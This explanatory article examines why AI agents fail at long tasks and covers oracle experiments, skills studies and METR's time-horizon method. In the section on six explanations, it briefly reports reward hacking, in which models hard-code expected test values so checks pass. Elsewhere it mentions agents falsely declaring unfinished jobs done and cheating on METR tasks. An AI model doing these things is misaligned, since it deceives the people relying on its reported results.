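# What limits AI agents: task scoping, environmental feedback and long-horizon work

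## What would it mean for something to hold an AI agent back?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. A program gives the model a request, carries out the action the model picks, such as opening a file or running a command, and returns the result so the model can pick the next one. People use agents to repair software, fill in web forms, look things up and run analyses. The models inside them have reached expert level in competitive programming and mathematics, yet the agents still fail at plenty of ordinary work. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists typical failures in which the agent loses track of an earlier decision, declares a half-finished job done, or drifts from its goal.

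Researchers disagree about what holds agents back. Sholto Douglas, who works on training models at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, argued in May 2025 that agents struggle because their tasks have vague boundaries, the facts they need are scattered across many files, and they often get no sign of whether an action worked. He did not think intellectual difficulty was the main limit. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. For example, a model with more knowledge helps if agents lack knowledge, but may do little if the request was ambiguous.

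### One small repair

In a hypothetical case, a shop's software prints the date 28 February on an invoice issued in Auckland on the morning of 1 March. A developer sends an agent a one-line request, "Invoice dates are wrong for New Zealand customers, please fix."

The program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, combines that line with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends the whole text to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that follows in OpenAI's coding agent. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is an instruction for the scaffold to carry out. Here the first tool call might be a search for the word "invoice". The scaffold runs the search, adds the list of matching files to the end of the text and sends everything back. The agent opens the likeliest file and finds that the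 date comes from a shared function in another file, which uses universal time, thirteen hours behind Auckland in March. It edits that function and runs the project's tests. One test fails, because the monthly sales report uses the same function and needs universal time. The agent undoes the edit, changes only the line that prints invoices and runs the tests again. They pass, so it writes a message saying the bug is fixed, and the loop stops there whether or not the job is done.

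Actual runs are similar but longer. In *ORACLE-SWE*, a Microsoft and Georgia Tech study of coding agents, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) counted an average of eight files read, nearly nine edits and between eleven and twelve test commands per task.

All of that text has to fit in the model's context window, which is the limit on how much text it can handle at once, including its own reply. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single request, enough to fill the window. Once the text passes a set length, Codex compacts it by replacing it with a shorter version. If the shorter version omits the detail about the sales report, the agent has to find it again or do without it.

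Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for coding agents, consists of real problem reports from popular Python projects. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026), a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking others, and models' scores rose from 40% to over 80% in one year. These scores reflect both the model and the scaffold. Chen and colleagues report that the scaffold is often the greater limit, since the same model finishes longer tasks with a better scaffold, but they also say that measuring how much each contributes remains an unsolved problem in the field.

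### Douglas, Bricken and the "extra nines"

Douglas had earlier blamed reliability rather than scope and feedback. In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, a 2024 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that agents had not taken off because models could not keep working on a task for hours or weeks. Douglas disagreed and pointed to "nines of reliability", meaning the nines in success rates such as 90%, 99% and 99.9%. A job consists of a series of steps and fails if any one of them fails. If the steps are independent, a ten-step job succeeds about 35% of the time when each step is 90% reliable, and about 90% of the time when each step is 99% reliable. On this account, a slightly better model could quite suddenly make a useless agent useful. Douglas added that nobody had studied the matter properly.

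In May 2025 Patel asked whether the extra nines of reliability were still what stopped software agents from doing a full day's work. Douglas withdrew the earlier answer and said the limits were lack of context, difficulty with changes that span many files, and the scope of the task. Agents could handle great intellectual complexity when the problem was well scoped and the context focused, but they did worse when a task was amorphous or needed a lot of discovery and trial in its environment. Douglas then summarized this by saying that agents do well with a good feedback loop and struggle without one.

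That definition treats two kinds of feedback as one. Asked to explain the feedback loop, Douglas described training, in which developers reward a model when an automatic check, such as a software test, accepts its answer. This method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. But a test can also help an agent during a job, as it did with the sales report, without any training. An agent might have one kind of feedback and lack the other.

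Douglas also distinguished between a task's intellectual complexity and its time horizon, meaning how long the work runs. (Researchers now also use "time horizon" for a measurement, the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.) Douglas said models had reached the highest levels of complexity in several fields but had made only a shaky start on long-running work. A contest problem in mathematics is complex but short. Patel's own test case was a longer, less complex task, doing a tax return from start to finish, which meant going through an inbox for hotel bookings and deciding whether the champagne was a business expense. Douglas expected that an agent could click through the tax software within a year, but not that anyone could trust the result.

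Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, was not persuaded. "I still think that it's the nines of reliability," Bricken said. Bricken argued that with the right scaffold or prompt, models could already do far more sophisticated things than most users assumed. In an early demonstration, an agent had planned a camping trip well, but the web is full of cookie banners and other obstacles. Bricken attributed Claude's trouble in the public experiment where it plays the video game *Pokémon*, however, mostly to its use of its memory system. Patel thought that models mainly lacked the human ability to learn on the job.

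These are the impressions of three well-placed people, two of them employed by a company that sells agents, and none had an experiment to settle the point. The two positions also may not clearly disagree. Reliability describes how often steps fail, while context, scope and feedback are reasons why they fail. An agent that opens the wrong file one time in ten has both a 90% success rate on that step and a problem with discovery. The positions differ only if "reliability" means the errors that remain when the agent already has everything it needs.

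### Six explanations and what each predicts

With reliability narrowed in that way, six separate claims are on the table. They make different predictions, and the invoice repair shows how.

Perhaps agents lack knowledge. For example, the model may never have learned how computers store dates, or may have learned it badly. If so, failures should cluster in obscure subjects and occur in short tasks as well as long ones, and adding a paragraph of background facts to the request should prevent many of them.

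In its narrow form, Bricken's step-error explanation is that every action carries a small risk of a slip, such as a mistyped name or a misread line. If that is right, success should fall steadily as steps are added, repeated attempts at the same task should fail at different steps, and extra facts or directions should help little.

The problem may instead be the request. Scoping means settling what a task includes, what counts as done and what must be left alone. The developer in Auckland did not mention whether to correct invoices already sent, or whether the shared function was off limits. Such a task is underspecified, meaning that its instructions omit something a correct result depends on. If scoping is what limits agents, they should often do competent work on the wrong task, and fuller instructions or a question to the user should help even on short jobs.

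Discovery means searching for facts about a particular environment by looking and trying things. It differs from knowledge because the model could not have learned from a textbook which function this shop's invoices use. If discovery limits an agent, its success should drop as the number of places to look grows, and rise sharply when somebody points to the right file.

Agents without environmental feedback should fail in a different way, by not noticing their mistakes and reporting success. Environmental feedback is information from outside the model about whether an action worked, such as a test result or an error message. Without a test for the sales report, the agent's first edit would have looked perfect. Even with feedback, an agent can pass the check without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. Douglas raised this problem unprompted, saying that models sometimes write the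 expected values straight into the code so that a test passes.

The last candidate is weak memory, as when an agent finds a crucial fact at step 12 but no longer has it at step 90. Signs would be repeated searches, edits that contradict earlier ones, and a decline in performance once the record of the task outgrows the context window. Chen and colleagues warn against treating a long task, a long context window and a long-term memory as one thing. An agent with a small window can get through a long task if its scaffold summarises well, while one with a huge window may still start each session with no memory of earlier ones.

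### Looking for the bottleneck

Here, a bottleneck is the factor whose improvement would raise an agent's success most if everything else stayed fixed. It depends on both the agent and the set of tasks. For example, a benchmark of one-file repairs will make discovery look unimportant, even if it matters in larger projects.

A low score doesn't show what is holding an agent back. If an agent fails 60 of 100 tasks, any of the six explanations, or a mixture of them, could account for the failures. The fault may even lie with the task rather than the agent. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the most likely reason is a broken task. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked one particular location.

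Experts find it surprisingly hard to read the records of failed runs and label each with its cause. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours labeling runs in which several agents worked together, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. Experts did somewhat better in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). Their first-round agreement was 0.72 on which component caused the failure and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

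More careful labelling would not remove the difficulty. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 labelled failures and judged the labels uncertain in 14, often because the agent had tried several plans in one run and each had failed in a different way. They also found failures that any one of several changes could repair, so those failures have no single cause. They instead treat each label as a guess, change the suspect step, and run the task again from there. This confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the guesses.

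An oracle experiment applies the same idea to a whole set of tasks. The researcher gives the agent one missing thing, in perfect form, and measures how much its success rate rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent completes 40% of its tasks. It completes 45% when given the missing facts and 70% when given the right files. Discovery, or finding the right files, is the bottleneck of the two, because removing that problem adds 30 points while supplying the facts adds 5. On 100 tasks with a single attempt at each, a 5-point gain could easily be luck. These results also don't show what would happen if the agent had both kinds of help. If it then reached 75%, the two gains would simply add up. If it reached 90%, the facts would add 20 points for an agent that has the right files but only 5 for one that doesn't, so there would be no single measure of how much knowledge matters.

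Li and colleagues ran a real experiment of this type on three software benchmarks, using GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They extracted five kinds of clue from the reference solutions and the official tests, added one at a time to the request, and left the agent to find everything else as usual. These were the results for bug fixes:

| Clue supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
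| Existing tests that must keep passing | 29.2% |
| The places in the code to edit | 37.1% |
| The functions that the fix should use | 37.7% |
| The chain of code that runs up to the fault | 39.8% |
| The tests that reproduce the bug | 67.3% |

Giving the agent the right location added 14 points, and giving it the reproduction test added 44. The larger gain can't be credited to feedback alone, because a test that reproduces a bug also supplies scope by specifying exactly what the repair must achieve. When Li and colleagues replaced the body of the test with a plain-language summary of the requirements, the benefit shrank by only 4%, and they concluded that most of it came from the clearer requirement. An oracle can combine two factors, and separating their effects takes a further experiment.

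The clues also interacted. On Python tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, GPT-5 solved 31.7% when it had the chain of code and 34.1% when it also had the location, which the chain largely reveals. With the location and the reproduction test together, it solved 80.0%. With all five clues, every tested combination of model and benchmark reached at least 97%. This supports the view that these models can write the repair once they know what and where it is, although the five clues were drawn largely from the answer and together come close to revealing it. Because the clues were perfect, these results are also an upper bound. When a stronger model searched for the clues instead, the location added 6 to 12 points and the test added 19 to 28.

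If an agent improves when given something it lacked, the lack was holding it back, but a failure to improve is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because a fault further along can hide the benefit. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated investment agent that contains no language model. One component of the agent estimates whether the market is in a boom or a crisis, and a second turns the estimate into scenarios for the decision. Giving the agent perfect knowledge of the market's state made no detectable difference to returns, but the scenario component was passing on only 29% of the contrast between good and bad markets, so the knowledge barely reached the decision. Performance recovered once Alzahrani bypassed that component.

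The same could happen in Auckland, where an agent that receives the right file but can't test its edit may do no better than before. A researcher who looked only at finished repairs would then wrongly rule out discovery as an obstacle. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents that do security work, avoids this mistake by supplying just enough information to clear one suspected obstacle, then checking whether the agent gets past that point before checking whether it completes the task.

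## Are agents short of knowledge?

The invoice repair needed at least three kinds of knowledge. The time difference between Auckland and universal time is a public fact that a model can learn in training. Knowing to check what else uses a shared function before editing it is know-how, or knowledge of procedure. The monthly sales report's dependence on this function is a local fact, found only in one shop's code.

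*A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes passive knowledge, which a model absorbs in training, from active knowledge, which an agent gets by opening documents or using tools while it works. Active knowledge is the kind an oracle experiment can supply.

### What the models know

The most direct measure of how well models know public facts is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), it has 6,000 questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. For one question, the model must give the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a particular phrase. Models are instructed to say so if they don't know an answer. Right answers raise the net score, wrong answers lower it, and admitting ignorance doesn't lower it. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many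 wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the benchmark came out in November 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' standings with 44. The company then removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the harder version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 and answers 79% of the questions correctly. These figures imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and declines, or only partly answers, the remaining 9%.

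Recall has improved a great deal in a year, but models still invent facts. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to get right. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second only to Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but reports a hallucination rate of 59%, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A low hallucination rate probably matters more to an agent than a few points of accuracy, because an agent that recognizes a gap in its knowledge can look the fact up, while one that guesses will base later steps on the guess. Stored facts also go out of date. If a programming library changed its commands after a model's training ended, the model may confidently write the old ones.

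*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) compared models with public weights and found that factual accuracy clearly tended to rise with size. But the larger models did not consistently hallucinate less, and some small ones, such as Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2, had better net scores than models of similar or greater size. Developers can thus improve recall by building a bigger model, but the comparison can't show whether the extra recall makes a better agent, since bigger models differ in other ways too.

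### Exam scores and job scores

The argument that agents aren't limited by missing knowledge usually starts from a contrast like the one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which experts with PhDs score 65%. It also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can find its way around unfamiliar environments, although the scaffold affects that result. It did much worse on agent tests, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which consists of long jobs on a computer desktop, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Snorkel AI, one of Terminal-Bench's supporters, reports a similar score of 58.2%, plus or minus 2.8, on its *Terminal-Bench 4.0* leaderboard.

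Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In the table below, the Terminal-Bench scores come from Snorkel AI, and the others come from Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026.

| Test | Contents | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions from many fields | 57.2% | 74.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Long jobs on a computer desktop | 79.5% | 89.3% |
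| Terminal-Bench (4.0 for Astra, 4.1 for Fable) | Command-line work | 58.2% | 65.8% |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 20.8% | 41.3% |

It is tempting to read the gap as proof that knowledge is no longer the problem, but there are several difficulties with this.

Percentages on different tests aren't directly comparable. Terminal-Bench's maintainers drop a task once every model in the latest generation solves it in five out of five attempts, so the test always leaves room for improvement. GPT-6 Astra scores 89.9% on version 2.1, released in May 2026, according to Artificial Analysis. Someone who looked only at that version would see little room for improvement. Scores also change quickly. The best models scored about 34% on version 3.0 when Terminal-Bench published it in July, and by late September Claude Opus 5.5 had reached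 64.8% on version 4.0, which kept most of the same tasks.

Scoring rules matter as well. The OSWorld figures above give partial credit for unfinished jobs. Claude Opus 5 gets 70.2% on that basis in OpenAI's table, but 44.3% on Snorkel AI's list, which counts only jobs that the agent completes in full. (The sets of tasks also differ somewhat, so not all of the drop is due to the scoring.)

A more basic problem is that the exams with near-maximum scores mainly test reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 requires almost no factual knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning scores are far higher than its agent scores, but on Humanity's Last Exam, which requires a lot of factual knowledge, it scored 57.2% even with tools, about the same as on the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench.

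A model that solves nearly every problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 can complete only about a fifth of a set of freelance projects, so public facts and the ability to reason through hard problems are not enough. But the model could still be short of knowledge, in the form of know-how or local facts.

Comparing models with each other is a somewhat better test. If public facts were the main limit, models that know more should also get more work done. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 67%, and beat GPT-6 Astra on Humanity's Last Exam by 65.6% to 57.2%. It also led by four points on OSWorld 2.1, but it trailed by ten points on AutomationBench and by three on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' general intelligence index but no higher on its index for coding agents. However, OpenAI reports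 a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) reports that the benchmark has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional subfields and that over 250 experts helped build it.

These comparisons are some evidence against the idea that agents are limited mainly by their knowledge of public facts, but they involve only a few models, which differ in many ways. For example, Fable 5.2 scored nearly nine points higher than its predecessor on Humanity's Last Exam and more than twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. The scores can't show whether the two gains are related.

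### Giving agents what they might lack

Web search is the obvious way to supply public facts. In an Anthropic table reproduced by CodingFleet, access to tools raised Claude Fable 5's score on Humanity's Last Exam from 56.8% to 64.5%, and GPT-5.5's from 41.4% to 52.2%. Tools can help with calculation as well as lookup, so search may account for only part of these gains. Even with tools, each model missed more than a third of the questions. Skilled non-experts with web access also miss most questions on GPQA Diamond, scoring 34%, about half of what experts score.

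Most experiments with know-how use skills, which are written instructions that the scaffold makes available to the agent for a particular type of task. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested 18 agent configurations on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected. The skills raised the success rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with gains ranging from 4.1 to 25.7 points across configurations. Short procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation.

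*SoK* (2026), a review of work on agent skills, includes results from an earlier round of SkillsBench which suggest that such instructions do more than remind a model of things it already knows. Skills that people had selected raised the average from 24.3% to 40.6%, whereas skills that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 points. If the instructions were only reminders, the models' own should have helped too. The models evidently lacked something in the selected skills, or at least could not put it into words unaided. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, solved 27.7% of the tasks with skills, more than the 22.0% that the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 solved without them.

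*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) cites SkillsBench figures showing that the benefit was 51.9 points in healthcare and 41.9 in manufacturing, but only 4.5 in software engineering. A likely reason is that public text contains much more about how to program than about how people in a hospital or a factory do their work. If so, conclusions from coding benchmarks, which dominate research on agents, will understate how much know-how matters in other fields.

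*When Skills Don't Help* reports an experiment in which skills had little effect. Agents attempted 15 hacking challenges three times under each of four conditions, using tools that already returned concrete results. They succeeded in 77.8% of runs without skills, 84.4% with a set of templates, and 86.7% with the most comprehensive instructions. With 45 runs per condition, these gains are only three or four extra successes, which could be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit as large as the SkillsBench average.

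Extra instructions can also do harm. On one of the hacking challenges, the agent failed all three attempts without skills, succeeded twice with a curated set, and once with the comprehensive set. The extra lessons apparently led it towards symbolic execution, an elaborate way of analyzing programs. In SkillsBench, agents did worse with skills than without on 16 of 84 tasks.

*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found that skills gave a stronger model only small average gains. GPT-5.4 fully solved 47.6% of tasks unaided, 49.0% with handwritten skills and 50.1% with skills generated by a language model. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 44.0% to 39.5% with handwritten skills. The effect varied widely by type of work. In data science, generated skills raised GPT-5.4's score from 42% to 55%. In software engineering, GPT-5.4 scored 32.6% under all three conditions, which fits the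 pattern in SkillsBench.

Know-how still helps some recent models. *Learning by Doing* (November 2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 work through tasks, turned its verified runs into skills, and gave those to other models. The skills added 8.6 points on average on a test of customer support at a bank (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 11.9), and between 8.4 and 11.4 points on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a benchmark of workflows in company software. Opus 5.5 without skills had outscored every one of these models on every benchmark, so the gains show that the weaker models lacked know-how that could be extracted from a stronger model's work, but not what limits the strongest models. With the skills, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed about 57% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks, while Opus 5.5 without them had passed 52.8%, though with only one attempt at each. This hints that the skills contained more than Opus 5.5 could reliably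 use itself.

The form of the help also seems to matter. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) extracted several kinds of skill from records of agents at work. Agents without skills passed 26.6% of the time on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional services work. The clearest gains there came from ontologies, which are organized accounts of a field's concepts, relationships and rules. Step-by-step workflows seemed to help by making agents more likely to carry a change through all the linked records instead of stopping when they reached a decision.

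Automatic methods have not yet replaced people as a source of know-how. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrites skills to improve them. On tasks that the agent could not solve alone but solved at least 40% of the time with human-selected skills, its success rate with the program's skills was only 29.2%. The rate was 30.5% on tasks that the agent had failed both alone and with human-selected skills. Part of that second result may be chance, because an agent that fails a task on the first few attempts will sometimes solve it on a later one.

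### Local facts, and facts that go unused

In software, local facts seem to help more than general know-how. In Li and colleagues' experiment, naming the functions that a fix should use added 14.5 points, over three times the gain that SkillsBench found for software skills. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and the names came from the correct solution.

An agent in an ordinary firm has to find such facts for itself. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) simulates a bank with about 700 interlinked internal documents. Agents must serve customers and change their accounts according to the bank's policies. They struggled to retrieve the right documents, which is a problem of discovery. They also struggled to reason accurately about the policies, which a better search tool would not fix.

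*CL-bench* (2026) tests models on 1,899 tasks that depend on material they are unlikely to have met in training. All of that material is in the text the model receives, so it doesn't need to search. GPT-5.1, the best of the models tested, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Later models may well do better, and the marking is detailed, with about 17 criteria per task. Still, the result matters for interpreting the experiments with skills, because an agent that gains little from a document may have known the contents already or may have been unable to apply them.

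Studies of failed runs also find both missing knowledge and knowledge that went unused. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) lists five recurring kinds of failure in long computer tasks. In one, agents had weak domain knowledge and struggled to interpret and produce the specialized files of particular professions. In another, they missed information from their instructions, the environment or the user, though it was usually available. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real business software, found that specialist terms on crowded forms often led agents to confuse fields. But more often the required record was missing altogether because the agent had never reached or attempted that step, so the paper names planning and navigation as the primary bottleneck. Both papers' explanations are judgments about causes and could be wrong.

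Agents score very low on some tests of professional work. The best results on Snorkel AI's list are 15.8% on MBABench 2.0, where agents build financial models in spreadsheets from 101 expert-written tasks, and 30.5% on a test of insurance underwriting. A lack of expertise could explain such scores, but the underwriting tasks also scatter incomplete evidence across several places, so even an agent that knew the trade perfectly could miss what it needs. Separating the two causes would require giving agents an underwriter's working rules and rerunning the same tasks. SkillsBench ran roughly this kind of test in healthcare, and its gain of 51.9 points is the strongest evidence so far that agents lack know-how in some professions.

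## How long a task can an agent finish?

Two of the rival explanations, step errors and weak memory, imply that agents will do worse on longer tasks. The best-known measurements of how success depends on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its chart of the "time horizon" of successive models has circulated widely outside the field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs," according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

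### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related work that take people between one second and 30 hours. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes three seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, with only examples to reveal the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for a graphics chip so that a tool for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. A program scores every result.

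METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a single very slow attempt counts for less than in an ordinary average. For the 2025 study, people made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR used researchers' estimates for the 21 tasks that had no timings.

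The agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues did eight runs per task, and METR now does six, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold for each model, then starts about a thousand runs on the main set. It marks each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is human-level performance. Reviewers re-score runs in which the agent cheated.

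Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. The formula is

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The fit gives h, the agent's 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket equals zero and p is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect on the prediction as going from ten hours to twenty.

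For example, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR figures quoted at the time in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two points determine the curve. For σ(x) to equal 0.8, x must be the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. The difference between the logarithms of 137 minutes and 25 minutes is 1.70, so β is 1.386 divided by 1.70, or about 0.815. For a one-hour task, the bracket is 0.826. Multiplying it by β gives 0.673, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 66%. For an eight-hour task, the predicted rate is 26%. Each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 43%.

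The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute, but METR doesn't report 99% horizons. It says that measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute figure is therefore only tentative support for Bricken's "nines of reliability".

### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, reached 110 minutes. Across the models in between, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days.

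In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat on them. That left 228 tasks. METR also re-tested 14 models. The choice of tasks turned out to affect the growth rate considerably:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
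|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row is a weaker check than it appears, since METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. The trend line since 2023 became steeper because estimates for older models fell and those for newer ones rose. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, to about three and a half minutes each, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two suites measure slightly different trends.

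Estimates for a single model are therefore imprecise. METR has estimated o3's time horizon at 110, 94 and 121 minutes at different times. Part of the variation comes from the software that runs the agents. When METR switched to a new system, o3 and GPT-4o did significantly worse on the same tasks, although the effect on their horizons was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. Kwa and colleagues argue that the growth rate is more reliable, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all models in the same direction.

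The length of task that agents could finish soon outgrew the tasks used to measure it. When METR's Ajeya Cotra made forecasts in January 2026, the record was about five hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

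### Why the older suite stopped working at 16 hours

On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks shorter than that length and many longer ones. Most of the tasks that determined the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them.

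The logistic curve magnifies the effect of this shortage. Suppose one agent succeeds on 80% of the longest tasks and a slightly better one succeeds on 90%. On 31 tasks, they differ by about three successes, but with the slope from the GPT-5 example, that difference would multiply the estimated horizon by about 2.7. Once agents pass nearly every task, a few lucky or unlucky results can therefore move the estimate by many hours. The curve may also cross 50% at a length beyond most of the tasks, so that METR has to infer the crossing point from the curve's slope at shorter lengths. Cotra gave the same reasons for not taking the 12-hour figure literally, and pointed out that the human times for long tasks were more often guesses.

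METR responded by adding tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing a report by The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra is among these models.

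A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is almost twice as fast as the seven months in the 2025 paper, but it falls between the rates METR had already found for models since 2023 and since 2024. So the update mainly extends a fast trend to longer tasks and doesn't show a new acceleration. A rough check gives a similar rate. Going from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour week in September 2026 takes nearly three doublings in ten months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

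Extrapolating from their trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the current rate continues, models would reach 167 hours in spring 2027.

### What the number means

The hours in a time horizon are the time a task takes a person, and METR describes the horizon as a measure of the task's difficulty. A horizon of 40 hours therefore doesn't mean that an agent can run unattended for 40 hours. On tasks they complete successfully, agents are typically several times faster than people. They write code faster, look fewer things up, and often write a whole program in one go where a person would build it in stages.

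METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could do them at the same time. Searching ten million words for a few facts doesn't count as long work either, because it is just as easy to divide. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed.

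The 50% is also an average over tasks at the edge of an agent's horizon, and the agent's chance of finishing a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. Whether an agent can finish a particular two-hour job therefore depends mostly on the sort of job it is, and trying again after a failure will often not help.

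METR compares agents with skilled people who are new to a project. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so neither the person nor the agent needs to know the project's history. Most jobs, by contrast, draw on earlier conversations, unwritten habits, and familiarity with the company's own code. METR says a two-hour task is best understood as what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours, and that an eight-hour horizon would not let an agent replace a professional for a working day.

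Kwa and colleagues tested how much this choice matters on a small set of real repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A repair that takes a maintainer ten minutes could take a contractor 50 minutes to three hours. On the GPT-5 curve, the chance of success is 89% for a ten-minute task, 69% for a 50-minute task and 44% for a three-hour task.

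### Criticisms and replies

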